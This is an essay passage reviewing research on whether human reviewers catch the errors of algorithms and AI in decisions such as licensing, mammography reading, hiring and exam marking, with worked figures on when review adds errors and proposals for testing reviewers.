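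Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, including an earlier version of Canada's directive. Seven call for "meaningful" human input. None requires anyone to test, before an algorithm goes into use, whether people can oversee it.

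Green concludes that people mostly can't correct an algorithm's mistakes. They are bad at telling good predictions from bad ones, so they follow wrong advice and reject right advice. Police officers in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges readily depart from risk scores, but often to jail people whose scores supported release.

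He thinks this is partly inherent in the job. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. He also objects that requiring a human reviewer makes a bad algorithm look safe and shifts the blame to its operator. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

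Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm before they rely on anyone to oversee it. An agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Until an agency has such experimental evidence, Green would presume that oversight doesn't work.

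This is a demanding standard, and the evidence for it is a little less one-sided than Green's conclusion. He doesn't count how many studies support each side, and he cites one in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also uses "oversight" to mean a human in the loop, so his criticism doesn't apply to people who audit a system's results in bulk.

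### When checking adds errors

Whether review helps depends on how often reviewers correct the software's mistakes and how often they overturn results that were right. Suppose software decides 10,000 candidates' results and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers correct 20 of the errors (10%) but also overturn 98 of the 9,800 correct results (1%). The number of wrong results rises from 200 to 278.

If the software's error rate is *e*, reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, and they wrongly overturn a share *f* of its correct results, then review lowers the total only if

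c > f × (1 − e) / e

With *e* at 2% and *f* at 1%, reviewers have to catch more than 49% of the errors, and that share rises as the software improves.

| Software errors per 10,000 | Share reviewers must catch, if they wrongly overturn 1% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | more than 9% |
| 500 | more than 19% |
| 200 | more than 49% |
| 100 | more than 99% |
| 50 | impossible |

The result also differs for refusals and approvals. Suppose the software passed 8,000 of the candidates and failed 2,000, with 100 mistakes in each group. Mistakes are four times as common among the failed candidates, so reviewing that group helps if reviewers catch more than 19% of its mistakes. Reviewing the candidates who passed helps only if reviewers catch more than 79%.

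But reviewing only the fails would still license more unfit people. If reviewers overturn 20% of the wrongful fails and 1% of the rightful ones, they pass 20 fit candidates and 19 unfit ones. Total errors fall by one, to 199, while the number of unfit people with a licence rises from 100 to 119.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what many certification rules require.

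Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. For decisions between fixed options, such as pass or fail, that shortfall was 0.27.

It mattered a lot who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the pattern:

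| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one don't know when to distrust it, so their corrections are close to guesses. If this is right, requiring a person to decide improves accuracy mostly where the person was already a better judge than the machine.

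The comparison with the better of the two is somewhat harsh, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the scores, and a board choosing in advance may pick the wrong one. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern when they looked only at generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The increase in this shortfall from 0.23 to 0.35 could easily be chance.

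The 2026 figures have limitations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The researchers also included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that are already out of date. Adding a person lowered performance most when the AI outperformed people, so stronger models may well make the loss bigger.

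### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, measured what people do when the machine is wrong, which these averages don't show. In the study, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

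| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the system's mistakes and rejected some of its correct suggestions. If these percentages hold for the system's 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, a very experienced radiologist would make between 11 and 12 mistakes in 40 mammograms and an inexperienced one about 15, compared with 12 for someone who copied the system.

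A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a product in use should be. The figures also compare radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have read the images without any suggestion.

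A smaller study from July 2026 fills part of that gap. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that their eyes settled on the images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods.

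The tool also marked something suspicious in 14 healthy cases. On these cases, the readers did better with the tool than alone, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. They seem to have examined the marks and dismissed some of them, whereas an unmarked cancer gave them no mark to examine.

False alarms from AI do mislead some people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each interpreted 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each group had only 30 readings, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

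A licensing reviewer could easily have the same trouble with missing marks, as when an adjudicator gets a clean package because the AI left out Lena Ortiz's arrest. So reviewers probably find it harder to catch mistakes that harm the public than mistakes that harm the applicant. This is only an analogy, since nobody in these studies was reviewing licence applications.

### Biased advice about job applicants

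Two large experiments on hiring found that people passed on an AI's bias, but they disagree about how closely people follow it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington recruited people online to screen CVs for *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, and earlier raters had judged their work histories about equally good. Two of these four were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The final data covered 528 participants and 1,526 rounds.

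Without AI, or with AI that favoured neither group, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI always recommended one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. When the bias was less extreme, they matched it closely. In one condition, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Even people who rated the advice as poor often shifted their choices towards it.

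Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop don't deal with this problem. That is fair, but the experiment was a hard test. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. Each participant also saw at most two rounds of biased advice. A preference for white candidates is much easier to notice in two thousand decisions than in two, which suggests that a board should look for this kind of error in its statistics rather than expect individual reviewers to find it.

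For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The applicants were real people who had already done a test task, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well on it.

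The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned them that relying on the generic kind could lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed both kinds equally. They slightly favoured women when deciding without AI, but discriminated against women when using the generic AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, says human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

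But these professionals hardly deferred to the machine. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. Some participants overrode the fair AI in favour of the kind of applicant they had said they preferred. So human review let part of the machine's bias through and added some of its own. (Participants' pay depended on performance and not on fairness, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two, so they had a financial reason not to resist it.)

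Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap between 90% and 55%. The Washington participants had four minutes and little reason to prefer one good candidate to another. The European professionals had just stated their own preferences, and their applicants differed in visible ways.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

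This conflicts with the mammography results less than it seems to, because the studies tested different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a person, while Dratsch tested whether they follow it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts bad advice from experts and algorithms alike would show no extra trust in the algorithm in the Dutch study, but would still make errors in the German one. The second question matters more for a board, because its reviewers will see the software's recommendations whether or not they trust them more than a person's.

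In their second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they had been made more alert by a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud. If so, people can learn to resist this kind of advice, but a board would need another way to teach them.

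### Doctors and examiners who use language models

Language models might make the problem worse, because a fluent explanation can sound convincing even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but identified no studies that tested it directly.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. Doctors can also ignore a model that is right. In a trial described by *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

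The most encouraging result comes from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help with those of specialists who didn't, and could distinguish them no better than chance. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. It is weaker evidence that doctors correct mistakes, because if the chatbot was usually right, doctors who trusted it completely might write much the same notes as doctors who thought for themselves.

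Studies of exam marking have mostly measured how well models mark, not whether people would catch a bad mark. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), which used student work from two computer science exams, found that a model could start marking honest attempts far too harshly and that testing it with a single prompt wouldn't reveal this. The researchers therefore regard human oversight of important grades as a requirement. That may be wise, but the people who test the model should look for this problem, because an examiner who later receives 300 scripts with proposed marks is poorly placed to notice it.

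*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that models' errors were often within the range of disagreement between human markers, but that nearly all the models were consistently either too generous or too harsh. This kind of error is hard for a reviewer to correct. An examiner who would have given an essay 15 out of 27 may reasonably accept a proposed 16. If she does this for every essay, the whole group gets an extra mark, and some candidates pass who shouldn't.

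*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) leaves final grades to the instructor and recommends that the system flag uncertain or inconsistent cases. It notes that human graders also compare borderline answers and revise the marking rules when unexpected answers turn up. An instructor who only approves proposed scores one at a time could easily stop doing this.

### What makes review better

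The best-supported improvement is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, though he presents it as a promising idea that needs more testing. Reviewers can still change their minds for bad reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then again with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they kept their rating but became more or less confident in it, the main reason was trust in the AI.

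A board can avoid this by sending disagreements to someone else, as exam boards can when an examiner and a model mark separately. Suppose the software in the earlier example gets 200 of 10,000 results wrong, and reviewers working alone get 5% wrong, independently of the software. The two will make the same mistake on 10 candidates and disagree on 680. If a third person decides those 680 and is right 85% of the time, 102 of them will end up wrong. The total is then 112 errors, compared with 200 for the software alone, even though the reviewers are less accurate than the software.

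But people and software tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If they shared 100 mistakes instead of 10, the total would be 175.

Planted test cases are the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors. The unqualified fifth candidate in the Washington experiment was one such case. Participants chose that candidate in 15% of the original 2,300 rounds, which shows how often they weren't reading properly, and the researchers discarded those rounds. A board could plant 30 wrong recommendations among a reviewer's cases over a year and make sure that none takes effect. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would find about 24 of them, compared with about three for one who catches 10%. These experiments don't show whether planted cases also make reviewers more careful. The radiologists in Dratsch's study received wrong suggestions 30% of the time in the main part of the test, and that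 alone didn't make them alert enough.

There is little evidence that giving reviewers more time per case helps them correct the machine. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes, so their study can't show whether eight would have made a difference. There is better reason to think that the difficulty of checking matters. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer of Owen Pratt's crane test who can click on "struck pole 4" and see those five seconds of video may do better than one who has an extra ten minutes but only a score sheet. Even if extra time doesn't guarantee better reviews, reviewers need some minimum, because nobody can properly check a 15-minute recording in two minutes.

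Training has had mixed results. Green reports that it can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output. In the Washington study, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. They seemed to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Practice without good feedback may not help. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

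Long professional experience helped in both radiology experiments that compared groups. A board can't give reviewers that experience quickly, but it can choose reviewers who already have it.

The evidence on explanations is also inconsistent. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, studies with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

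Tracking how often reviewers override the software is easy, and Green recommends it, partly to check whether they do so more often for some racial groups than for others. But the rate alone can be misleading. The table uses the same 10,000 candidates and 200 errors.

| Reviewer | Results changed | Errors corrected | Correct results overturned | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
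| Catches 10%, wrongly overturns 1% | 118 | 20 | 98 | 278 |
| Changes 2% of results at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| Never makes a mistake | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect reviewer and the one who picks cases at random have the same override rate. An empty override log is still a warning sign, but a board that sets a 2% override target may just get random changes. The board needs someone to check a sample of the overrides and some cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine.

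Some agencies make staff justify each override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This might prevent careless changes, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier than overriding it. Requiring a short reason for agreement as well would remove that incentive, though reviewers might soon paste in the same sentence every time.

A more radical option is to divide the decision between the person and the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in studies where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. This is only a correlation, and in the 2024 analysis just three experiments had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, with no clear result. For a licensing board, software might check transcripts and dates while people judge whether an old conviction still matters. Neither would review the other's answer to the same question, although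 someone would still need to catch errors in the transcript checks.

### How far this applies to certification

The studies are good evidence that people often accept wrong advice, but weaker evidence for any particular number for licensing. Radiologists are a fairly good comparison in some ways because, like an examiner watching a crane test, they are trained professionals who judge one case at a time against a standard. But radiology researchers can learn from a biopsy or years of follow-up whether a patient had cancer, while licensing boards rarely find out whether the people they refused were fit. Boards therefore have no easy way to measure how often their reviewers catch wrong advice in real cases.

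Hiring is a weaker comparison because the participants had to prefer some candidates to others, while a board can license everyone who meets the standard or no one. The AI may have had the most influence in the Washington study when it broke ties between equally good candidates, which a licensing reviewer doesn't need to do. But hiring resembles the parts of licensing that depend on character and past conduct, where reviewers have no answer key and their own preferences can affect the result.

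Errors were also much more common in some of these experiments than they should be in a licensing system. A reviewer who sees one wrong recommendation in fifty has less reason to stay suspicious than a radiologist who sees three in ten, so licensing officials could catch a smaller share of errors. But they might also be more careful, because they have more at stake than someone earning $8.65 for an online task. Their decisions could end a career, and they may have to defend them at a hearing. The experiments don't show which effect is bigger.

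The findings matter most for essays marked by a model, recorded practical tests, disciplinary files and clearance packages, where a person could in principle see that the software is wrong. They hardly apply to multiple-choice exams.

Boards could get better evidence from their own files. A board could take 400 closed cases on which an expert panel agrees, attach a wrong recommendation to 40 of them and a correct one to the rest, and have its usual reviewers decide them under their usual workload. A second group should decide the same cases with no recommendation, because otherwise the board can't tell a reviewer who followed the software's mistake from one who would have made it anyway. Forty wrong recommendations would be enough to estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about 15 percentage points, which would distinguish 10% from 49%. The 360 correct ones would only roughly show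 how often reviewers overturn good results, since a rate of 1% would produce about four cases. When the software rarely errs, this rate matters more than the catch rate, but measuring it properly would take a few thousand correct recommendations.
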